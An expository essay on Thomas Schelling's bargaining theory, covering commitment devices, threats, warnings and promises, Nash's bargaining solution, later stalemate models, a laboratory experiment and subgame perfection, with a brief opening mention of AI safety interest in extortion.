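# Commitment, threats and strategic irrationality in bargaining theory, and their later use in AI safety

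## The bargaining problem that Schelling took up

Bargaining theory is the part of economics and game theory that covers situations where all parties would gain from an agreement but disagree about its terms. For example, a buyer and a seller may haggle over the price of a house, a union and an employer over a wage, or two governments over a tariff. Usually both sides would prefer any of several possible agreements to none, but the better an agreement is for one side, the worse it is for the other. Economists and game theorists try to explain which agreement the parties reach, and why they sometimes reach none.

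In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up some of his options. The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which extended the argument to threats, promises and nuclear deterrence. The British philosopher Derek Parfit drew on Schelling in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to argue that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. From about 2009, writers on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, returned to these ideas when they asked how an artificial agent should respond to extortion.

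Schelling had his main idea, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", well before 1956. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, he traced it to graduate school, where he had read reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, but not the book itself. That book, published in 1944 by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, founded game theory. Schelling then spent five years in Europe and Washington working on the Marshall Plan and on military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea at work. He began to write it down only after he moved to Yale in 1953.

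Schelling was not much of a game theorist then. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history of his nuclear thinking, shows that he had trained as a Keynesian macroeconomist, building models of national income. It also quotes his later remark that he published the two works the Nobel committee stressed most "before I knew any game theory". The 1956 essay is very probably one of the two. He argued with the game theorists in detail in the later chapters and appendices of the 1960 book.

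### Pure bargaining

Schelling began by distinguishing two sides of bargaining. On the "efficiency" side, bargainers look for terms that leave both of them better off, as when an insurer saves money and pleases a client by paying cash instead of repairing the client's car. Schelling set this side aside to study the "distributional" side, where a better bargain for one party means less for the other. For example, when two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one, one of the drivers has to back up. Such situations contain an element of what he called pure bargaining, in which each party is guided mainly by what he expects the other to accept.

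One of Schelling's examples is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer, which the seller would rather keep than sell for less than $16,000. Each knows the other's limit. Any price between the two figures leaves both better off than no sale, but they can't settle on one by reasoning alone. At $18,000, the seller has a reason to hold out for more, knowing that the buyer would have paid $19,000 rather than lose the house. But the buyer has a reason to hold out for less, knowing that the seller would have taken $17,000 rather than lose the sale. Even at $16,000, where the seller can go no lower, the buyer could still go higher, and the seller knows it. Schelling wrote that "there is no resting place", because at every price at least one of them would have conceded more, and the other knows this.

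Neither better information nor cleverness helps here. The example already gives both parties all the information there is. Each party concedes only if he thinks the other won't, and what the other will do depends on what he thinks the first will do, and so on. Thinking harder only adds more expectations about expectations, none of which rests on a fact about the house.

Buyers and sellers of houses do reach agreement, however. Schelling concluded that if the logic of the situation does not determine the outcome, the parties' tactics may. He was most interested in tactics by which a bargainer makes himself unable to concede.

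### A game of Chicken

Game theory models this kind of problem as a game, which consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. A payoff is a number that represents how good the outcome is by the player's own standards, so players prefer higher payoffs.

The game of Chicken takes its name from a dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each driver can yield or hold his course. Each cell below lists the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

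| | Second driver yields | Second driver holds course |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **First driver holds course** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash proposed as a general solution for games, is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only his own choice. If both drivers yield, either could raise his payoff from 2 to 3 by holding course, so this is not an equilibrium. If neither yields, either could raise his payoff from 0 to 1 by yielding, so this isn't one either. In each of the two cells where exactly one driver yields, that driver gets 1 and would get 0 by holding course, while the other gets 3 and would get 2 by yielding, so neither wants to change. The game therefore has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning strategies that don't involve choosing at random. Each driver prefers the one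 in which the other yields.

A driver's best choice depends on the probability *p* he assigns to the other driver yielding. The expected value of an option is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Yielding has an expected value of 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, and holding course has an expected value of 3*p*, so holding course is better when *p* is above one half and worse when it is below. If each driver decides by tossing a coin, neither can do better by changing only his own strategy, so this is a third equilibrium. The drivers then crash one time in four, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5, less than the 2 he would get if both yielded.

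Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gave the standard justification for focusing on equilibria. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the prediction would be self-defeating. This argument is powerful when a game has a single equilibrium, because it rules out every other prediction. But Chicken has two pure-strategy equilibria, and the argument gives no grounds for choosing between them.

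The house sale has the same defect on a larger scale. If the buyer and seller each wrote down one final price and traded only if the prices matched, every price from $16,000 to $20,000 would be an equilibrium, because neither could gain by changing his price alone.

Leaving the matter unsettled can waste what the two sides could have gained. Myerson analyses a game similar to Chicken in which two people each decide whether to claim an asset worth 9. A lone claimant gets the 9, a person who defers gets nothing, and if both claim, they fight and each loses 1. The two pure equilibria amount to ownership by one person or the other. In the equilibrium where neither is the recognised owner, each claims with probability 9/10. The expected payoff of claiming is then 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0, so on average neither person gains anything from the asset.

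### Nash's solution, and why Schelling went elsewhere

Nash also had a way to pick out a single bargain. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, left the haggling aside and asked what properties a reasonable outcome should have. His two bargainers are highly rational, know each other's tastes fully and are "equal in bargaining skill". Each has a utility function, a numerical scale of preference that also covers gambles, and Nash set both scales to zero at the point where the two fail to cooperate. He then laid down three conditions:

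- The bargainers never settle on an outcome if another available one is better for both.
- If they would settle on some outcome from a large set of possibilities, they still settle on it when other possibilities drop out of the set.
- If the set of possibilities looks the same from both sides, they gain equally.

Nash proved that the only rule that meets all three conditions is to choose the outcome with the largest product of the two gains. If utility is proportional to money, the buyer's gain from the house at price *P* is 20,000 − *P* and the seller's is *P* − 16,000. The product is largest at $18,000, where each gains $2,000. Nash's own example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have no money. Under his rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The two utility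 scales have no common unit, so these numbers don't show that Bill did better than Jack. The rule would choose the same trade if all of Jack's numbers were doubled.

In 1950 Nash assumed that neither party could harm the other without the other's consent. He dropped this assumption in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) to allow threats. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, describes the model as having two stages. Each party first chooses what it will do if talks fail, and then each states a demand. If they fail to agree, both must carry out their threats.

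The only effect of a threat of this kind is to move the point from which Nash measures the gains. Suppose two people can share $100. Without threats, they get $50 each under Nash's rule. Now suppose the first person can threaten to do something if talks fail that would cost him $10 and the other person $40. His share is then the *x* that maximises (*x* + 10)(140 − *x*), which is $65. It has risen by $15, half the difference between the two losses. If the threat would instead cost him $40 and the other person $10, his share would be only $35, so he would do better not to make it.

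Schelling used the word "threat" differently from Nash. He pointed out in a footnote that Nash's threatener asks for *some* agreement in the efficient range, while his own demands a *particular* one and threatens mutual damage if it is refused. "Ninety dollars for me, or I do it" is a threat in Schelling's sense. If the other person believes it, he compares getting $10 with losing $40 and accepts the $10. He would do the same even if carrying out the threat cost the threatener far more than $40, as long as he still believed it.

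The two accounts differ because they assume different things about what a party can bind himself to. Nash's bargainers can always cancel their threats by reaching an agreement, whatever its terms. If one of them could irrevocably refuse every agreement except his favourite, he would win by doing so first. Later theory suggests that the two accounts are more compatible than this contrast implies. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* models parties who try to commit themselves before talks begin but may later find that they are free to compromise. As both parties' power to commit shrinks to zero, the outcomes approach a generalised form of Nash's solution, so Nash's account can be read as describing bargaining in which the parties can barely commit themselves.

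Schelling mainly objected to Nash's third condition, symmetry. Nash's defenders held that symmetry follows from rationality, because a rational bargainer won't expect an equally rational opponent to concede more than he would in the same position. Schelling replied with an example in which two people may share $100 once they agree how to divide it, and they readily settle on $80 and $20. The one who takes $20 explains that he expected the other to demand $80, that the other expected him to accept, and that each knew what the other expected. All of these expectations were correct, so neither person made a mistake unless symmetry is already part of the definition of rationality.

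This is a good argument against the claim that rational people *must* split evenly, but it is not evidence that they often do otherwise, and Schelling did not offer it as such. He also saw that the two people need a reason to settle on the same division, since there are 9,999 ways, counting in cents, for both to get something. Symmetry can be that reason, and so can a precedent or a figure that happens to be on the blackboard. Schelling thought that mathematical solutions like Nash's, when they work at all, work in this way, by drawing the attention of people who find them compelling. A husband and wife who lose each other in a department store may both head for the Lost and Found, while two mathematicians might look for a geometrically unique spot.

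Schelling also complained that a perfectly symmetrical negotiation leaves the negotiators nothing to do. An earlier paper by Nash, also called *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) and issued by the RAND Corporation, a defence think tank, does model the negotiation itself, and derives the solution once from that model and once from axioms. Schelling's example was two people who will share $100 if their offers are compatible when a bell rings at midnight. Changing an offer takes both of them the same short time, so there is a last moment at which either can begin a change, and at that moment each must choose without seeing the other's choice. Neither has to agree to anything before then, so either can wait for this final choice, which makes the earlier talks pointless.

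Schelling then added a turnstile to the room. A player can leave through it but can't come back, and his last offer stands until the bell. The first player to write down $80 for himself, make sure the other has seen it and walk out gives the other a choice between $20 and nothing. A coin toss could decide who starts nearer to the exit, which would make the game fair beforehand, but the split would still be lopsided. The player who has left has no further control over what happens in the room, but he gets his $80 because the other player would rather have $20 than nothing.

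## Commitment: gaining by giving up options

The player who walks out through the turnstile has made a commitment. A commitment is a visible, irreversible step that removes some of one's own options, or attaches a penalty to them, to change what another party does. Few bargainers have a device like the turnstile, and Schelling spent much of his 1956 essay on what they can use instead.

### The bet on the house

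The buyer in the house sale would pay up to $20,000, but he wants the seller to believe that he won't go above $16,000. Saying so won't convince the seller, who knows what the house is worth to the buyer. Schelling observed that it is usually easier to prove something true than something false. For example, a firm can prove its real costs with audited accounts, but it has no such evidence for costs it has made up. The buyer should therefore make his claim true. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, which would reduce the house's value to him to $16,000. This would convince the seller, but the buyer would then pay $16,000 for a house worth $16,000 to him and gain nothing.

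A bet works better. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. The house is still worth $20,000 to him. At any price *P* above $16,000, he gains $20,000 − *P* on the house but loses $5,000 on the bet, a net loss of more than $1,000, so he would rather not buy. At $16,000 he keeps his full gain of $4,000. A seller who knows this has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

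The forfeit has to outweigh what the buyer could still gain by conceding, which is almost $4,000 at a price just above $16,000. In general, with a forfeit of *F* he would still pay any price up to $20,000 − *F*. A forfeit of $3,000 would leave him willing to pay $17,000, and the two would be back to haggling over a narrower range. A forfeit of $4,000 is just enough, since paying $16,001 would leave him one dollar worse off than not buying. The extra $1,000 protects him if the seller suspects that the house is worth a little more to him than $20,000.

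The seller gains nothing by selling at exactly $16,000, and Schelling acknowledged that the seller might refuse out of spite. A cautious buyer could set the bet at $16,500 instead, which would give the seller a $500 gain from the sale.

A more serious weakness of the bet is that the seller may be able to buy off the third party. The third party collects only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, which the bet is meant to prevent. So the seller can offer the third party $100 to cancel the bet, and tell him that otherwise the house will go for $16,000 and he will get nothing. The third party does better to take the $100. If the seller then gets $18,000 for the house, he is $1,900 better off than if he had sold it for $16,000.

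Schelling explained the weakness by calling the forfeit a "transfer cost" rather than a "real cost". Paying it would only move money from the buyer to the third party, so the three of them together would lose nothing. If all three can negotiate, they still have $4,000 to share and no more reason than before to share it in any particular way. The bet binds the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to bring into the talks. The buyer could therefore bet with somebody far away, or with too many people for the seller to approach. Schelling also imagined firms that would specialise in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

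### Devices for binding oneself

Schelling knew that the bet was artificial. Whether a bargainer can find a workable device depends on who he is, who he is dealing with, and what the law and local institutions allow. Any device also has to meet three conditions:

- The other party must see it and understand it, because a commitment he doesn't know about can't change what he does.
- The bargainer must be unable to undo it, or able to do so only at a high cost.
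- He must make it before the other party has bound himself to an incompatible demand. After that it can only produce a stalemate, in which each party has bound himself to terms that the other cannot accept and they strike no bargain.

One common device is an agent with fixed instructions. Suppose a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 for the house, and the board cannot meet again for several months. A seller who knows this has no reason to press the agent for more. American trade negotiators have a similar advantage when a law fixes their position and Congress won't reconvene in time to change it. If they were free to get the best terms they could, their foreign counterparts might expect them to concede rather than let the talks fail. The device stops working if the agent can telephone for new instructions, so slow communication helps.

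An agent may also have incentives of his own. After a car accident, the other side may doubt that a private citizen would take the trouble to sue. His insurance company is more likely to sue because it has many future claims to settle and a reputation to protect.

Public pledges bind a bargainer by giving him an audience that will punish him for retreating. Schelling's example is a union that wants a wage of $2 and expects management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, union officials persuade the members that the company could pay $2, and even that negotiators who settle for much less must be incompetent. The officials would then lose their positions if they accepted $1.60, and management can see this. But the tactic works only if the audience learns both the initial demand and the final settlement. A party with no audience may therefore insist on closed talks. If both parties have audiences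 and fear a stalemate, they may agree on secrecy.

Political scientists call the penalty for such a retreat an audience cost. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, cites survey experiments by Tomz (2007) as direct evidence that voters impose it. Dutta also cites the talks between Canada and the United States from 1985 to 1988 over the waters of the Canadian Arctic archipelago. The Canadian government had publicly claimed sovereignty over these waters, and Canadians came to see the dispute as a challenge to that claim, so Canada's negotiators had little room to compromise. In a later round they avoided the question of sovereignty, which removed this constraint, though in effect they had backed down.

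Pledges can also fail. Tatur describes how the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, declared on 15 May 2015 that there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labour issues. On 13 July he signed a preliminary agreement that included pension cuts and a freer labour market, in return for an €86 billion rescue package. Most observers had doubted all along that Greece would hold to its "red lines", so the pledge met the condition of visibility but not of irreversibility.

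A bargainer with many negotiations ahead of him can stake his reputation on the present one. A union that deals with several companies can say that a concession to one would badly weaken its position with the others. A company that has only one plant and deals with only one union can't make the same argument. If the two parties will meet again over other matters, a bargainer can even stake his reputation with the other party himself. He says, in effect, that if he gave way now, the other party would think him soft next time.

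The opponent can try to loosen such a commitment by making the outcome hard to compare with the original demand. If part of the wage claim is replaced by fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage, outsiders can't tell how far the union has retreated. This hurts the union from the start, because management will press harder if it knows the union has this way out. Schelling thought that commitments hold better when they rest on a principle. It is hard to believe that a union can't go below $2.07½ when it could just as well have named $2.02¼, but if it has committed itself to a cost-of-living increase that comes to $2.07½, it has a reason to stop there. When an opponent has already decided to make a moderate concession, it is useful to help him find an argument that the concession is consistent with what he said before.

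In other cases the bargainer gives up his own power to prevent the bad outcome. Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". Before an accident, there is a moment after which nobody can prevent it, and the two people involved may lose that power at different times. A commitment leaves the last clear chance to the other party. If one driver speeds up until he can't stop, and the other realises it, the other has to yield. Legislators do something similar when they attach a rider to a bill at the end of a session, so that the President must accept the rider or lose the bill. The economist Arthur Smithies gave the name "coercive deficiency" to spending an annual budget so early in the year that the need for more money becomes irresistible.

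The speeding driver's commitment doesn't depend on a third party someone could pay to release him. But he also can't change his mind if the other driver isn't looking or has sped up too.

### A society in which everyone can commit

Schelling illustrated easy commitment by imagining a culture in which the words "cross my heart" absolutely bind anyone who says them, and everyone knows it. If the buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart", he gets that price, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". Once each knows the other's limit, the outcome depends on who makes the first firm offer, not on skill at haggling, because the other must then choose between a small gain and nothing.

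Now suppose that only some people belong to the cult that holds these words binding, and that everyone knows who they are. Only members can commit themselves. If the buyer is a member and the seller isn't, both know that the buyer can't raise his offer of $16,000 and that the seller can still accept less than $19,000. The seller is worse off because he is free to go back on his word.

Stalemate becomes possible when the buyer and seller bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer as soon as he signs it, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer may sign for $16,000 and the seller for $19,000 before either has heard from the other. The sale then fails, although both would have gained at any price in between. So before signing, each has to consider the chance that the other has already signed.

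A bargainer can gain by being out of reach. Suppose the seller is travelling and can send letters but not receive them. No letter from the buyer can deter him from signing a commitment, because he won't see it in time. If the buyer knows this, he knows he can avoid a stalemate only by not making a commitment of his own. Ignorance can help the seller in the same way. If the buyer knows that the seller wouldn't recognise the ceremony by which the buyer binds himself, he can't count on it to make the seller give way.

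The payoffs from the game of Chicken roughly illustrate how simultaneous commitment can leave both people worse off. Here "holding course" means signing a binding demand, and "yielding" means staying free to accept the other's terms. If neither person can see what the other is doing, then in the equivalent of the drivers' coin-toss equilibrium, each signs with probability 1/2. They reach a stalemate a quarter of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5, rather than the 2 he would get if neither could commit.

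The result in this example depends on the payoffs. Suppose a stalemate leaves each of them with −2 instead of 0. Each now signs with probability 1/4, because the expected payoff is then the same from signing (¾ × 3 − ¼ × 2 = 1.75) as from staying free (¾ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75). They reach a stalemate only one time in sixteen, and each expects more than before, because the worse outcome makes both less likely to sign.

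### Whether rational parties end in stalemate

The same game has two other equilibria in which exactly one party signs, so the calculation doesn't show that rational parties will reach a stalemate. Economists have since built more detailed models of commitment, and the results depend mostly on what each model assumes a party loses by backing down.

Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) began this line of work. Dutta's *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012) describes Crawford's model as having two stages. Both parties first state their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each then decides whether to stand firm or accept the other's offer. A party that backs down suffers a fixed loss, however much it concedes. Neither party knows how large either loss would be when making its demand, and each learns only its own before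 the second stage. A party may therefore demand a lot in the hope that its own loss from backing down will be large and the other's small. If both losses turn out to be large, neither party backs down and they reach no agreement, although neither has made a mistake. Tatur points out that Crawford fixed in advance how the parties divide the gains if both back down. The model can explain why bargaining fails, but it therefore explains little about who gets what when bargaining succeeds.

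In Muthoo's 1996 model, both parties know the costs of conceding from the start, and these costs rise with the size of the concession. According to Dutta, the parties in this model always reach an agreement, and a party whose cost rises more steeply gets a larger share. Muthoo used Nash's solution to determine the outcome when the parties' demands are incompatible. In a 2012 thesis, Dutta instead has the parties choose between standing firm and backing down, as in Crawford's model, and finds that they still agree.

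An example shows why known costs prevent stalemate. Suppose two people are dividing $100. They get nothing if they fail to agree, and each loses a dollar for every dollar by which they retreat from a stated demand. If the first person demands $80, the second can demand $50, which puts the total $30 too high. Backing down would give him $20 and cost him $30, so he would rather have no agreement. Backing down would give her $50 and cost her $30, so she would rather concede. Her high demand made retreat worse for him than no agreement, which committed him more firmly than he could have committed himself. If she demands $65 instead, no reply works this way, because he would have to demand more than $70 to rule out his own retreat, and she would reject any demand above $67.50.

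In this example, either person can end up with anything from $33 to $67. If backing down costs the first person $3 per dollar conceded and still costs the second person $1, her share is between $60 and $80. So the person who finds it harder to concede does better, as Schelling claimed, but she doesn't get everything. If both costs become very high while hers stays three times his, the range shrinks towards a single division of $75 for her and $25 for him.

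Dutta's thesis allows only one round of demands, and the 2023 paper extends the model to as many rounds as the parties need. A party incurs a penalty for accepting the other's offer within a round, but not for making a lower demand in the next round. Dutta defends this assumption by arguing that the public may notice an open concession more than a quiet change of position, as in the Canadian case. The main result is that parties agree at once if they know each other well enough to avoid any equilibrium that is worse for both of them. Strangers may make incompatible demands for some time, softening them from round to round, but there is a limit to how long this can last.

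As the costs of conceding grow without limit, familiar parties again converge on a single division, which also depends on their patience. A discount factor measures patience as the share of a gain's value that remains if the gain comes one round later. With equal costs and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the more patient party gets two thirds. This division follows a rule that the economist Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, which keeps the two parties' gains in a fixed proportion. It can differ sharply from Nash's solution. Suppose two equally patient people with equal costs divide 100 chips, which are worth $3 each to one person and $1 each to the other. Nash's rule gives each person 50 chips. In Dutta's model, the person with the more valuable chips gets 25 and the other gets 75, so each receives $75.

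Ellingsen and Miettinen reached a much gloomier conclusion in 2008. In their model, each party can try to bind itself before the talks at a small cost. The attempt may fail, but a party that succeeds can never back down. Both parties then try to commit themselves to taking everything. To see why, take a made-up example in which two people can share $100, each attempt succeeds half the time, and they split the money evenly if neither succeeds.

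| | Other person does not try | Other person tries |
|---|---|---|
| **One does not try** | $50 | $25 |
| **One tries** | $75 | $37.50 |

Each amount is what "one" can expect on average. Trying is better whatever the other person does, so both try, and each expects $37.50 instead of the $50 they could have had. They reach a stalemate when both attempts succeed, which happens a quarter of the time. If attempts succeeded nine times in ten, this would rise to 81 per cent. But if attempts always succeeded, a person who expected the other to try would get nothing either way, and might as well save the cost of trying. One of them could then take everything without a stalemate. So a commitment that might fail can do more damage than one that never fails, because each party has a reason to try in case the other fails.

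How long a commitment lasts also matters. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) studies parties who take turns making offers and can commit themselves for one round at a time, at a small cost that rises with the share they insist on. The parties agree immediately. The proposer has no reason to commit, because he can offer whatever the responder is insisting on and keep the rest. The responder therefore insists on as much as he can without making the proposer prefer to wait. If a gain loses a tenth of its value with each round of delay, the first proposer would get about 53 per cent in a long negotiation without commitments. When both parties can commit at almost no cost, he gets about 47 per cent and the responder gets 53.

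The delay returns when commitments last longer. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, modelled commitments that lapse after an unpredictable time. The parties commit to incompatible demands and wait until one commitment lapses. The terms are more equal if commitments lapse sooner.

Tatur's model of very weak commitments fits the Greek case better than any model in which pledges usually hold. His parties first commit to demands that are slightly too high to be compatible, then almost always settle in between. He gives the example of the 2015 wage talks in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, where the metalworkers' union demanded a 5.5 per cent rise, employers offered 2.2 per cent, and they settled on 3.4 per cent.

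Crawford's model and the 2008 model support Schelling's warning that mutual commitment can end in stalemate. In these models, the parties risk a stalemate because they don't know which commitments will hold. But when both parties know exactly what each would lose by backing down, they can foresee the stalemate and choose their demands to avoid it. Real negotiators are probably closer to the uncertain case. Schelling remarked that it is not "entirely clear to either of the parties" how strong a commitment is.

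### A laboratory test

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested commitment with 288 students in Jena, Germany. In each pair, a proposer offered a division of €12 and a responder set the smallest amount he would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing, so an agreement was worth €10 more to the two of them than no agreement. Each student played 16 rounds, always with a new partner, in one of three versions of the game:

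- In the *ultimatum* version, the proposer did not see the responder's minimum before making an offer.
- In the *unilateral* version, the responder could first announce a binding minimum, which the proposer saw.
- In the *simultaneous* version, both could announce binding minimums at the same time, before the proposer made an offer.

If the students had cared only about money and had expected the same of each other, the proposer would have taken everything in the ultimatum version. In the unilateral version, the responder would have committed to €10 and left the proposer with €2. The same should happen in the simultaneous version, because the proposer does better by waiting and then matching the responder's demand.

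Responders used their power to commit, and earned €1.24 more on average in the two versions with commitment than in the ultimatum version. But they demanded only about €6.45 on average, slightly more than half, and none committed to €10. Proposers in the ultimatum version were greedier. Seven of them claimed €10 or more for themselves, 39 times in all. Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that responders earned more than proposers when only responders could commit, but their comparison of the payoffs found no significant difference (p = 0.507).

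In the simultaneous version, proposers also committed themselves, although they had nothing to gain by it. Nearly everyone on both sides came to demand €5 or €6, and by the last rounds almost every pair reached an agreement, even though commitments on both sides could have produced many stalemates. Compared with the ultimatum version, agreement by then was about 21 percentage points more likely in the unilateral version and about 26 points more likely in the simultaneous version.

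Chlaß and Miettinen think the students cared about reciprocity and about leaving each other a fair range of choices. Responders may also have moderated their demands because of the payoffs. A proposer who faces a demand for €10 gets €2 whether or not he gives in, so he can refuse out of spite at no cost, like the seller who can get exactly $16,000 for his house. If the demand is €6, giving in leaves him with €6, so refusing is expensive.

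The results show that people can avoid stalemate when both sides can commit, but the experiment made this fairly easy. An even split of €12 is an obvious choice, and the students had 16 rounds to settle on it. Their commitments were also certain to hold, so the experiment did not test the uncertainty that causes stalemate in Crawford's model and the 2008 model.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), summarised by Chlaß and Miettinen, let responders choose how costly it would be to back down. Proposers conceded more to responders who had made backing down too costly to be worthwhile, but many responders chose a cost so low that they would still have done better to give in. Responders' demands also didn't depend on whether they would learn of the proposer's commitment before making their own, so the risk of a stalemate doesn't seem to have influenced them.

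## Threats: committing to a response one would rather avoid

A bargainer who makes a threat settles how he will respond to the other party, whereas the buyer who bets on the price of the house and the driver who speeds up until he can't stop settle what they will do regardless of the other party's actions. Schelling defined a threat as a declaration that one will do something if the other party acts in a certain way, even though one would plainly prefer not to do it when the time came. For example, a union may threaten a costly strike over a few cents an hour, or a driver may threaten to ram a car that doesn't give way.

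If the target ignores a threat of this kind, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would hurt both sides and gain the threatener nothing. The target can work this out in advance. People won't believe a man who says he will blow up the room he is in unless someone closes the window, if he can still back out. So to make an effective threat, the threatener must be committed to carrying it out, or at least appear to be.

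### Threats, warnings and promises

People also call it a threat when a householder tells a trespasser that he will call the police, but Schelling preferred to call this a warning, because the householder would want to call the police anyway. He is only telling the trespasser something true about his own incentives. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. A country that says it will fight if attacked is usually giving a warning, and so is a firm that says it will match a competitor's price cut. A warning that works benefits both parties because it prevents an outcome that neither wanted.

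A threatener who has bound himself has changed his own incentives, so when he tells the target, he is in effect giving a warning. To make a threat, he must therefore first commit himself and then inform the target. Someone giving a warning can skip the first step but may still find it hard to prove that he would act as he says.

Threats and ordinary commitments also differ in timing. A bargainer who commits himself unconditionally gains the advantage of moving first. A threatener commits himself to a strategy for the second move, so he needs the other party to move first. If the target can't act yet, the threatener must demand a promise instead. Schelling's example is a robber whose rich victim has no money on him. The robber must take a hostage while he waits for payment and convince the victim that he will return the hostage, without exposing himself to capture.

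A promise is a commitment that the other party welcomes. Its maker has to do something he would rather avoid if the promise succeeds, whereas a threatener has to do so if the threat fails. A threatener often needs both. In one of Schelling's games, the target gets 5 if he refuses a demand and goes unpunished, and 1 if he refuses and is punished. If he complies, he gets 4 if the threatener then spares him and 0 if not, and the threatener would rather not spare him. A threat alone fails, because the target prefers 1 to 0. If the threatener also promises to spare him, the target prefers 4 to 1 and complies. The promise leaves the target worse off, with 4 instead of 5, because without it the threat would have failed and there would have been no point in making it. Governments face the same problem with spies and conspirators, whom the fear of pursuit won't bring forward unless they are also promised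 immunity.

The wording of a threat matters because both parties will want a way out if it fails. The target can foresee this, so any visible loophole makes the threat less credible. Schelling advised threateners to leave themselves little room for judgment and to tie the threat to visible acts, such as carrying a weapon, rather than to intentions, such as planning to use it. In 1950 the Marshall Plan agency announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. But it had not yet fixed the basic allotments, so nobody could have checked later whether it had punished anyone, and few found the announcement plausible.

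Dividing a large threat into smaller ones can also make it more credible. If a government threatens to end all aid to a country that misuses it, the recipient may not believe the threat, because ending the aid would hurt the government too. If the government instead threatens a small cut for each small misuse, it can carry out the first few cuts without much harm to itself, and these show the recipient that more will follow.

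### Whether a threat has to hurt its target more

In *Games and Decisions* (1957), then the leading textbook of game theory, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described threats with the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me". On this view, judging whether a threat is plausible requires comparing the two parties' losses, even though their utility scales have no common unit. Luce and Raiffa thought that if both parties could make plausible threats, the outcome would depend on the parties' "bargaining personalities".

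Schelling replied with a game in which the target moves first. If the target refuses the demand, the threatener can do nothing, which gives the threatener 1 and the target 2, or he can do the harm, which leaves both with 0. If the target complies, he gets 1 and the threatener gets more than 1. Without a threat, the target refuses, because he knows the threatener will prefer 1 to 0. If the threatener has bound himself to do the harm, the target gets 0 by refusing and 1 by complying, so he complies.

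As with the demand for $90 out of $100, the threatener's own loss doesn't matter to a target who believes him. Even if carrying out the threat gave the threatener a payoff of −100, the target would still be choosing between 0 and 1. In one of Schelling's examples, someone at breakfast threatens to blow his brains out onto a companion's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. If the companion knows the threatener has arranged to have to do it, he decides about the toast just as he would if the threat were to throw scrambled eggs at him.

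Schelling took a real example of such a threat from a nineteenth-century history of India. The Bhats and Charans, revered as bards in the west of the country, carried large sums through dangerous territory without an adequate escort. If robbers approached, a bard threatened to gash his own limbs and finally to stab himself in the heart. The robbers usually gave way because they feared the disgrace and guilt of causing a bard's death. Carrying out the threat would have hurt the bard far more than the robbers, but they believed him because he was known to keep his word.

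The threatener's own loss does affect how strong his commitment has to be. A penalty he binds himself with must outweigh what he would save by backing down, like the forfeit in the buyer's bet. Schelling constructed a game in which one player needs a penalty above 3 to make his threat believable and the other needs one above 4. If the only penalty available is 3.5, only the first player can make a believable threat, and he wins. Luce and Raiffa's test wrongly favors the second player, because carrying out the first player's threat would hurt him more than it would hurt his target, while the second player's threat would hurt his target more than himself.

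### Subgame perfection

The Nash equilibrium alone can't separate a credible threat from an empty one. This becomes clear if Schelling's game is drawn as a tree, with the threatener's payoff from compliance set at 2:

- The target complies: the threatener gets 2 and the target gets 1.
- The target refuses, and the threatener then chooses:
  - He lets the matter drop: the threatener gets 1 and the target gets 2.
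  - He does the harm: both get 0.

A strategy is a complete plan, so the threatener's strategy has to include what he would do if the target refused. Two pairs of strategies are Nash equilibria. In one, the target refuses and the threatener lets the matter drop. In the other, the threatener plans to do the harm if the target refuses, and the target complies. Neither player can gain by changing only his own plan. The target would get 0 instead of 1 by refusing, and the threatener gets 2 whatever he had planned, because he never has to act. But the threat in this second equilibrium is empty, because the threatener would prefer to let the matter drop if the target did refuse.

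The German economist Reinhard Selten excluded such equilibria in 1965. A subgame starts from a single decision, made with full knowledge of what has happened so far, and includes everything that can follow. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the players never reach. In a tree like this one, such a set can be found by working backwards. After a refusal, the threatener does not carry out the threat, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0. The target therefore expects 2 from refusing and 1 from complying, so he refuses.

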